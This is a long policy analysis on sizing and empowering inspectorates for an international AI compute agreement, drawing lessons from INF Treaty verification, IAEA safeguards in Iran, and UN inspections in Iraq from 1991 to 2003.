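The treaty also gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections elsewhere: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Once a team of up to ten inspectors named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there and could not remove any banned items in the meantime. The team then had 24 hours to inspect the site, plus eight more if the escorts agreed.

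These visits covered only missile bases and support facilities that the two sides had listed, including ones that had since closed. Some of the remaining verification relied on satellites. The Americans worried that the Soviets might hide SS-20s at SS-25 bases, which American inspectors could not visit. So during the years when missiles were being destroyed, the Americans could ask the Soviets up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at a base and display the missiles to satellites within six hours.

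The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out this work. Early estimates were that it would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year, including for escorting Soviet inspectors, which any reciprocal agreement has to budget for. The agency started with about 40 people in February and had 120 that summer, when its teams had 60 days to check the declared numbers at more than 130 Soviet sites. At times fewer than 15 of the 120 were in Washington. The staff reached 241 in 1990 and 517 in 1991, but by then the agency was preparing for several other treaties, so the 1991 figure overstates what the INF Treaty needed.

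Inspectors did their heaviest work in the first two months. Inspection quotas could fall later because the missiles had been permanently destroyed and building a new SS-20 would still take about as much material. The inspection workload under a compute agreement would probably not fall in the same way, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given capability.

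### Finding a violation in time to respond

The Reagan administration did not promise the Senate that inspectors would find every missile. Its arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, conceded that the Soviets could hide some, according to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. He argued that they could keep a militarily significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that they would trust it less every year because they could not flight-test the missiles.

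The administration's standard was "effective verification". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explains that the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, and that this ability would itself discourage cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines the term in almost the same way and adds that the response has to offset the threat.

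This standard makes the inspectors' task much easier. Suppose they and the satellites have only a 3% chance of finding any particular hidden missile, independent of the others. They will almost certainly miss a single missile, but if a secret force needs 100 missiles to matter, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 3% is invented, and the chances would not be independent in practice, but the example shows why a small inspectorate can be good enough when small violations are harmless.

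Small violations were harmless because the United States did not depend on the treaty for its defence. In its message, the White House pointed out that American nuclear weapons would remain in Europe, along with British and French ones and more than 300,000 American troops. A few dozen hidden SS-20s would not have overcome those forces, and after discovering them Washington would have had months or years to decide what to do. The inspectors only had to report violations, because American and allied forces were already in place to respond.

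This standard would be harder to meet under a compute agreement. A single training run can be a significant violation, so there may be no harmless small ones. Nitze's point about flight tests does not apply either, because the owner of a forbidden model can test it indoors. It is also unclear how the other parties would respond. If they have stopped their own large runs, they can start again, but with similar chips they would finish later than the violator by at least the time they took to notice the violation. Thirty people at a gate might still be enough if the other parties kept a way to respond that worked faster than the run, but without one, more inspectors would not help much.

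### How the treaty ended

The inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, after 13 years. The ban had no end date, so from then on each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. A separate treaty on long-range missiles, START I, also let Americans monitor Votkinsk.

American officials became aware of a Russian problem after 2010, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that the end of inspections had left the treaty vulnerable. In November 2017 a White House official named the disputed missile as the 9M729, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The timing fits the Journal's argument, but it is doubtful that the old inspections would have caught this missile. The 9M729 is a cruise missile, and the gate inspectors were looking for ballistic ones. Short-notice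 teams could visit only the listed sites, so they would have found the missile only if Russia had put it at one of them.

The United States detected the violation but had no way to reverse it. The treaty let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, Washington gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Withdrawal freed the United States to build the same kind of missile but left Russia with the ones it had. The whole process took most of a decade, which the United States could tolerate because its other forces still deterred Russia. But a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete six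 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in less time than the six-month notice period alone.

### Who inspects in other treaties

Under the INF Treaty, two rivals sent their own people to inspect each other, which is normal for a treaty between two parties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In two-party treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. An international organisation did it 4.9% of the time in those treaties, and 47.4% of the time in treaties with many parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

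They also found that inspectors from organisations use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties themselves. By contrast, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven bans on concealment, are in two-party treaties.

These numbers are small. The percentages fit a split of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties and 38 in the others, with organisations inspecting under only 3 of the first group and 18 of the second. The comparison of remote monitoring would then rest on about 21 cases. The difference may also reflect what those organisations monitor, since stored nuclear material is easier to watch by camera than a mobile missile. Still, the pattern suggests that an American–Chinese compute agreement would probably use each side's own inspectors, as at Votkinsk and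 Magna, while a worldwide one would need a new organisation.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend such an organisation for AI, which would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring and send inspectors to follow up anomalies. They want unusual computing activity to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful protector. They expect two difficulties to be greater than they were for older inspectorates. Procedures would need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, and AI companies pay the relevant experts far more than an inspectorate does.

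### Gates at chip factories and data centers

Baker (2023) warns in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that AI agreements might be infeasible because they are hard to verify, even if states could agree on the rules. Gate monitoring could solve part of the problem, because chips are physical goods that must leave one building and enter another.

At a chip factory, resident inspectors could count the finished chips and record where each shipment was going. So few plants make and package frontier AI chips that a team of 30 at each would still be a small inspectorate. But the Votkinsk rules would need changing. Inspectors at Votkinsk could let most traffic pass because a missile is much bigger than ordinary cargo, but a chip fits in a hand. Inspectors at a chip factory would have to search parcels, or go inside the plant to compare the chips leaving with the silicon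 wafers that went into production. They could tolerate losing a few chips, because a theft would matter only if it involved thousands.

Inspectors at a data center's gate could confirm that the declared chips stay and that no others arrive. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, and a resident team would probably notice anyone moving them.

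Inspectors at a data center's gate could not tell what the chips inside were computing. An SS-20 missile was illegal wherever it went, and a measuring device could distinguish it from an SS-25. But the chips in a forbidden training run can be the same ones used to answer customers' questions the week before. The trained model doesn't have to leave as cargo either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which the owner can send over a cable or carry out on a portable drive. To learn what is running, inspectors need records from the chips and the network, which are inside the building. The INF inspectors stayed outside the factory, which made their presence easier for both governments to accept. A compute agreement would therefore have to ask for more access than Gorbachev gave.

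A reliable chip count still limits how quickly a site can break the agreement. At an isolated data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors who only counted chips could give years of warning if the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, they could count every chip correctly and still miss a training run that exceeded it.

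## A large inspectorate that cannot stop anyone: the IAEA and Iran

The INF inspectors watched two factories for two governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear sites around the world. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the agency checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use, through a system it calls safeguards. People who want a worldwide inspectorate for AI often take the IAEA as their model, partly because it has an explicit rule for how often to inspect. Iran is one of the countries the agency has inspected most heavily, and other states later bombed the sites it was inspecting there.

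### From a bomb's worth of uranium to an inspection schedule

The rule starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn that amount into weapon parts. It then sets a timeliness goal, the time within which inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium would take one to three weeks to convert, and the goal for them is one month. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months because the state would have to extract it first, and the goal is three months.

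| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Enrichment in centrifuges raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The IAEA counts uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched.

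The timeliness goal largely determines how often the agency inspects a site. A store of highly enriched uranium needs a check every month, and a store of natural uranium needs one every year. The agency measures inspection work in person-days, where one person-day is one inspector with access to a site for up to eight hours.

### Thirty-eight people in the field

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors had spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field the year before, according to NEI Magazine. That is an average of 38 people in the field worldwide each day, and about 11 days a year for each site. The agency has a few hundred inspectors; if it has 300, each spends about 47 days a year in the field and the rest on preparation, analysis and training. By comparison, the United States could keep 30 people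 at a single gate at Votkinsk, which came to almost 11,000 person-days a year.

The agency is also cheap. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, its current program and budget, sets the whole organisation's regular operating budget at €436.1 million. Safeguards usually take somewhat more than a third of that, or around €160 million, which is less than the cost of ten thousand H100 chips.

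Governments have kept this budget nearly flat for decades. In 1985 the largest contributors to the UN system recommended that it rise only with inflation, and it has had few real increases since. The amount of nuclear material and the number of states that accept wider inspections have both kept growing. Yet inspectors spent only a few percent more days in the field in 2023 than in one year in the late 2010s, when they spent 13,612.

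The agency managed this mainly by inspecting trusted states less. Once it concludes that all the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, it can check spent fuel there once a year instead of every three months. By June 2026 it had reached this conclusion for 75 states, according to the EU. In the agency's figures since 1980, each additional state under the lighter regime is associated with about 177 fewer inspection days a year. That estimate is rough, because almost everything the agency does grew over the same period. Cameras and sensors that send their data to Vienna should also save visits, but in the same figures inspection days did not fall as these devices spread, perhaps because the agency installs them where its workload is growing fastest.

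A compute agreement could not count on the first saving in its early years, because this kind of trust takes years to earn and the United States and China would start with very little of it.

The savings may also be running out for the IAEA itself. The EU noted that €124.2 million of the dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. In its comments on the draft budget for 2027, the EU also said it expects safeguards to need more money as nuclear material and facilities increase. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, counts 31 governments that have pledged to triple the world's nuclear power by 2050. Findlay doubts they will manage it, but thinks even partial success would add to the agency's work, especially in countries new to nuclear power.

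The sizing rule itself would be quite easy to apply to compute. The training threshold would replace the significant quantity, and the time a forbidden run takes would replace the conversion time. The run-time formula gives 29 days for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and three days to reach 10²⁴. If there were 500 declared sites of that size and each visit took two inspectors one day, monthly visits would need 12,000 person-days a year, close to the IAEA's worldwide total. Visits every three days would need about 122,000.

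### What the 2015 deal bought

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA had not known, partly because Iran was still under an old rule that required it to submit the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A plant could be almost finished by then. In 1992 the agency had introduced a stricter rule, under which states report a facility as soon as they decide to build it, but Iran did not accept it until 2003. A compute agreement would need a similar rule, since a data center also takes months or years to build.

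In 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

From December 2003 Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and requires more reporting. Iran stopped in February 2006, when the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

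Diplomacy slowed Iran's nuclear program for a while. On 14 July 2015, Iran and six powers, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a deal, the JCPOA, and the Security Council asked the IAEA to verify it, as the agency recounted in 2025. In return for sanctions relief, Iran agreed to run only about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep only a small stockpile. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards don't cover.

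Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general at the time, said its inspectors spent 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran and used about 2,000 seals on material and equipment. Those days were about a fifth of the agency's total field days, but they meant only eight inspectors were in the country on an average day. The Vienna office that ran the work had more than 250 staff by one count, most of whom the agency had moved from other duties without replacing them.

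The limits mattered as much as the inspectors, because they lengthened the breakout time. This is how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so:

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work per day

American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. With inspections a month apart, governments would have had most of that year to respond to a violation.

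The numerator can shrink without any new centrifuges. Uranium enriched to 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. The 5,000 centrifuges that needed a year starting from natural or low-enriched uranium would need less than a week starting from 60%, not counting setup time. A developer can similarly save a partly trained model and continue training it later. If a run would take 29 days to reach the compute threshold from the beginning, a saved model that has already had 90% of the allowed compute is three days from crossing it. Inspectors would therefore need to track saved models as well as chips.

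### Losing track, from 2018 to 2025

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it. The United States reimposed sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the deal's limits. In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, along with the deal's extra monitoring and the rule requiring early notice of new facilities. That April it began enriching uranium to 60%. In 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, and in 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

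Some of this loss was permanent. The agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and can't say how many centrifuges Iran has. Restoring the cameras would not recover the records for the missing years. Similarly, a break in chip tracking could leave inspectors searching for an unknown number of chips.

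The agency still measured the uranium itself well. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. This stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

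### The strikes, and the uranium nobody can find

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. American aircraft attacked three of the sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to pull all its inspectors out of Iran.

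Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law on 2 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA said in November that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November 2025 the board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time.

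The IAEA has since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and complained that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, although its own rule calls for monthly checks (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The agency also doesn't know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

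Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The Associated Press reports that Iran has also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its program, and has demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. Khrushchev likewise feared in 1963 that inspectors would find his missiles.

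Before the strikes, the agency knew the size of Iran's uranium stockpile almost to the kilogram, but it had no power to stop the centrifuges. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but afterwards nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where the uranium was. In early 2026 the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

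Bombing a data center could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips, but the owner might already have copied the model elsewhere, and the attack would drive out the inspectors best placed to look for it.

### Whether inspection failed

One view is that detection worked and the failure was political. The agency confirmed that Iran was keeping the 2015 deal, and the United States left anyway. The agency then reported each step Iran took away from the deal. Four years passed between Iran's first 60% enrichment and the first air strikes on Iran, which is far more warning than governments would get from most training runs. More inspectors in Iran would have changed little, because governments already knew the main facts and disagreed about what to do.

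A verifier with no agreed consequences behind it may invite individual states to use force. The IAEA can't punish anyone. Its board can report a state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. In Iraq after 1991, the threat of military action backed the inspectors, but in Iran's case each government decided for itself what a violation justified. The board's finding against Iran came one day before Israel attacked. The timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, since an operation of that size takes months to prepare, but it does show that no agreed procedure came between the finding and the attack.

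The 2015 deal's one automatic penalty was the return of UN sanctions, which any remaining participant could trigger and no veto could prevent. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, more than two months after the first strikes and six years after Iran began to exceed the limits. The sanctions returned in late September. So an agreed penalty may not be enough if nobody has to apply it by a particular date.

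The rules also had a gap, because Iran's safeguards agreement did not forbid enrichment to 60% as long as Iran declared it. Inspectors therefore could not report the activity that most alarmed other governments as a safeguards violation in itself. The finding of June 2025 instead concerned Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations.

Politics seems to better explain why one party abandoned a working deal in 2018, while the lack of agreed consequences explains more of what happened after 2021. Either way, the IAEA's size had little to do with the outcome.

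### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for AI modelled on the IAEA, and the phrase "IAEA for AI" has been common since. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, revisited the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in June 2025, while Iran was being bombed. He thinks such a body would need access to chip supply chains and the largest data centers, and a reputation for establishing facts impartially. The IAEA largely has comparable access in the nuclear field and such a reputation, but Brundage points out that these did not prevent the bombing. He still supports an IAEA for AI and considers it necessary for some purposes, but not sufficient.

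Brundage expects it to work best where states' interests coincide. Most governments don't want AI systems to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so they may accept common minimum standards and audits. But an inspectorate can't settle what to do about a state that believes it would be safer breaking the rules.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but even the United States and Israel disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. In AI, following the ten largest data centers may be feasible, but following the top hundred or thousand would be much harder. It may be harder still to know whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. The 2015 deal gave a breakout time of about a year, but Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an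 AI system could take hours or even seconds. He calls this plausible, not established, and suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help inspectors keep up.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and rates how feasible each would be for AI, based on the technology, the institutions required, the politics and the time needed. She does not address whether to copy the IAEA as an institution.

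- A database of public information rates high. The IAEA's own version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts who each follow particular countries spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting the results. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting rates medium. AI companies already publish some information about their models, and could add more about compute use and outside audits, but they would have to be willing.
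- A full inventory of the hardware in each data center rates low, because it would require a central authority with the power to demand it.

These ratings describe what is possible today, with no agreement in force. An agreement that limited compute would supply the authority that Krawec finds missing, and everything else would depend on the inventory. The inventory would be only modestly difficult technically, because chips come in whole units that inspectors can count. The database would still help find undeclared sites and would need very few staff. Krawec also recommends the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and what public sources show, so that a false statement must pass three separate checks.

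### Where uranium is easier

Many of the agency's other tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and AI inspectors would miss these most. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years, even after someone has tried to clean it. In early 2023, inspectors sampled equipment at Iran's Fordow plant and found particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the level Iran had declared. A chip, by contrast, is physically almost the same after a forbidden training run as before. The evidence is in logs and stored files, and if the owner deletes them, it is lost unless inspectors have arranged beforehand to keep their own copies.

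Ordinary businesses also have little use for highly enriched uranium, so any unexplained stock of it is suspicious. But thousands of firms own or rent AI chips for ordinary commercial work. An inspectorate for compute would have to examine a lot of innocent activity, much of it commercially secret, to find the small share that is relevant to the agreement.

The significant quantity is also stable because it is based on physics, and the agency has used 25 kg of uranium-235 for decades. A training threshold would have to keep dropping, so a budget that grew only with inflation would fall behind much sooner than the IAEA's has.

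One clear advantage of compute is its narrow supply chain, which Brundage thinks would be much easier to monitor than the nuclear one. An inspectorate that watched the chip factories from the first day might avoid the gap in monitoring that opened at Iran's centrifuge workshops in 2021.

The largest difference is that the IAEA does most of its work in states without nuclear weapons and has far fewer duties in states that have them. A compute agreement would have to concentrate on the United States and China, which have most of the chips and are the most able to refuse. Two countries with much stronger air forces could bomb Iran's enrichment plants without risking their own survival. No country could bomb an American or Chinese data center without that risk, so if either government ignored a finding, the other would need a way to stop the training run without starting a war between nuclear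 powers.

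## Inspections backed by an army: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The IAEA had no force of its own to use against Iran, but in Iraq two smaller inspectorates worked under the threat of American military action. The first inspected from 1991 to 1998, until the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. The second inspected for 16 weeks before the war began, while an invasion army gathered nearby.

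### What the first inspectorate could do

A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. That April, the UN Security Council set the terms of the cease-fire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest.

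According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq's first declaration listed some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied any biological weapons program. Iraq obstructed inspectors that June. In August, *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment or record. In October, *Resolution 715 (1991)* covered long-term monitoring and confirmed that UNSCOM itself could name additional sites to inspect. The inspectors could also copy documents, take samples, question people and fly over the country, and Iraq was liable for the cost.

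UNSCOM used these powers with very few permanent staff. Stephen Black, who worked at its headquarters, gives the numbers in the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002). UNSCOM had about 50 headquarters staff in New York, another 50 support staff in Bahrain and Baghdad, and a budget of about $30 million a year. Governments lent most of the inspectors and equipment free of charge. UNSCOM sent more than 250 visiting teams of three to more than 80 people, and kept monitors in Iraq for five years.

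Under inspection, Iraq eventually declared more than 80 Scud missiles, about 30,000 more chemical munitions than it had first admitted, and work on the nerve agent VX. It admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk and filling bombs and warheads with biological agents. The IAEA's separate team uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons program. By October 1997 that team had used a little over 5,000 person-days of inspection, supervised the destruction of more than 50,000 square metres of factory floor, and arranged the removal of all weapons-usable nuclear material from the country.

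Accounts differ on how much of this the inspectors achieved alone. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *U.S. Policy Toward Iraq* (2002), Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, credited them with uncovering the biological program. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, replied that defectors had told the inspectors where to look.

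### Blocked inspections and four days of bombing

The broad legal powers did not guarantee access. In September 1991 Iraq blocked the first UNSCOM team that planned to use helicopters, according to a United Nations chronology. Later that month Iraqi officials detained nuclear inspectors who had found a store of documents, and confiscated the documents. The next day the team found a second store, and for 96 hours the Iraqis would not let the inspectors leave with the documents. Garry Dillon, who later led the IAEA team, judged Iraqi cooperation with it "essentially adequate" from late 1991 until August 1998. UNSCOM had more trouble, and the Security Council condemned Iraq for refusing it access in 1996 and 1997.

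By then the Council's permanent members were divided over Iraq. UNSCOM lost support because of reports that American intelligence had used it for its own spying. The United States had indicated that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, remained in power, and Dillon writes that this "shattered" Iraq's motivation to cooperate. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether.

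UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors on 16 December 1998, and American and British aircraft and missiles began striking Iraq that night. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment argues that this operation, Desert Fox, was meant to damage the weapons programs directly rather than bring Iraq back into compliance. Inspectors did not return for almost four years. As in Iran in 2025, the countries that used force gave up their best source of information about what they were attacking.

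### A plan for armed inspections

In August 2002, with the Bush administration threatening to invade, Mathews and a group of former inspectors, officers and diplomats proposed "coercive inspections" as an alternative to war. The Security Council would create an Inspections Implementation Force to back the new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, and the United States would promise not to invade as long as inspections were working.

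Charles Boyd, a retired US Air Force general, designed the force. He proposed an armoured cavalry regiment on Iraq's border with Jordan, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. His air component would be two to three times as large as the American and British patrols that already kept Iraqi aircraft out of 60% of the country's airspace. Boyd gave no headcount, but RFE/RL (2002) put the total at about 30,000 troops.

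UNMOVIC's civilian chairman would decide which sites to inspect and whether soldiers should come along, without asking the Security Council each time. Boyd expected that perhaps most inspections would not need them. For the others, he proposed these rules:

- The force commander would tell Iraq the time and area of an inspection, and no Iraqi aircraft could fly and no ground forces could assemble or move there until it was over.
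- The force could attack any Iraqi unit that broke this rule, along with the base it came from.
- Riot-control troops would deal with crowds that Iraq sent to block a site.
- The chairman could withdraw the inspectors and call in aircraft to destroy the site.
- A major obstruction, or a pattern of smaller ones, would release the United States from its promise not to invade.

The power to call in aircraft makes the plan the closest precedent for an inspectorate with its own power to stop violations. If the aircraft were already on call, they might act within hours, fast enough to stop even a three-day training run. The plan offered less against smaller obstructions. Boyd told the House committee that the force was not meant to fight its way into every site. Its main purpose was to make the threat of invasion believable, so he wanted it to have enough equipment in place to become an invasion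 force once more troops arrived, but to be small and international enough not to look like one.

### The objections in 2002

Woolsey feared that even a brigade inside Iraq would be a hostage, like the American brigade in West Berlin, which everyone knew would die if the Soviet divisions around it attacked. Boyd replied that every option carried risk and that an invasion force would face greater danger while it assembled. A diplomat from a Security Council country called the plan "lunacy" because civilian inspectors would not want to enter Iraq with soldiers beside them.

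Representative Howard Berman had heard that the military could not enforce a ban on driving. Boyd answered that he meant only short bans in a limited area. But his paper called for a force that could cover two-thirds of Iraq for up to 24 hours.

Representative Gary Ackerman asked what would trigger an invasion, and offered to bet $50,000 that Iraq would cause a delay. Boyd said the trigger was obstruction of an effective inspection process. Someone would still have had to decide whether a locked gate or a two-hour wait counted as obstruction, and the permanent members of the Council would probably have disagreed. A compute agreement could define some triggers more exactly, such as a set number of missing chips or of hours without a signal from a meter.

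Richard Perle, who advised the Pentagon, raised the more basic objection that Iraq would never need to block inspectors if it hid its weapons well enough. The inspectors would find nothing, support for inspections would fade, and Iraq would keep the weapons. Mathews answered that the inspectors already had years of records and knew where to start.

Mathews also wrote that the plan's most fragile condition was Iraq's belief that obstructing the inspectors would bring a US invasion and that complying would prevent one. If Saddam Hussein expected an invasion either way, he would have good reason to keep whatever weapons he had.

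### Sixteen weeks of inspections

The Security Council never created Boyd's force, but in November 2002 it passed resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. In a later Carnegie report, Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues considered this the core of their proposal. The inspectors who arrived on 27 November had no soldiers with them. Ten UN security officers guarded their Baghdad offices.

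UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) lists 202 staff in Iraq at the end of February, including 84 inspectors, and eight helicopters. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) reports that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before its inspectors left. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. Together, the two agencies averaged almost nine inspections a day. By March, well over 200,000 American and British troops were in the region, more than 2,000 for each UNMOVIC inspector.

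The inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 Al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than 150 kilometres. They also found 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA found no sign of a nuclear weapons program.

On 7 March UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), he said he needed more staff to check underground sites and road traffic, but would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. Dillon, who expected nuclear monitoring in Iraq to need about 2,000 person-days a year, had similarly thought that doubling the effort would be easy to justify, but that it was far from clear this would double the assurance.

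The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country for more than a year. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began.

### How far access followed the threat

Iraq's behaviour broadly fits the idea that inspectors get access when a threat of force is credible. Terence Taylor, a former chief inspector, writes that Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998 once the Council was divided and the threat of substantial force had faded. After Desert Fox the United States made fewer threats, and Iraq became more defiant. When the Bush administration threatened to overthrow the government, Iraq let inspectors back in. UNMOVIC always inspected without notice, and it got prompt access in almost all cases. Blix told the Council this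 "may well be due to the strong outside pressure".

The pattern has exceptions and other possible causes. Iraq held the nuclear inspectors for four days in September 1991, months after losing a war to the coalition. The Council was also more united in 1991 and 2002 than in 1998, and Mathews thought no amount of force would work without that unity. The size of the threat mattered too. Patrick Clawson of the Washington Institute, who also contributed to the Carnegie report, observed that occasional air strikes had not made Iraq cooperate, apparently because Saddam Hussein expected them to stop before they endangered his rule.

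The threat of force was also more effective at getting inspectors into sites than at getting them information. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages, but UNMOVIC's experts found little new in the part about banned weapons. The inspectors requested 54 private interviews with Iraqi scientists and conducted 14. The same limit would apply at a data center, where inspectors would need records and help from the engineers as well as entry.

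### The price of keeping an army ready

A threat of invasion costs far more than the inspections it supports. Assuming one deployed soldier costs $100,000 a year, which is probably low for American troops, Boyd's 30,000 troops would cost $3 billion a year, a hundred times UNSCOM's budget, and 200,000 troops would cost $20 billion. Under the Carnegie plan, Iraq would pay and most of the force would go home within about two years.

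Clawson was more worried about the political consequences. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours would have to host a large foreign army aimed at another Arab state, which could strengthen Islamist opposition to their governments. Iran might think the army was aimed at Iran. The hosts would expect favours from Washington for accepting the troops, while many Americans would expect favours from the hosts for protecting them. Saddam Hussein could also tell his neighbours that Iraq would always be there and the Americans might leave.

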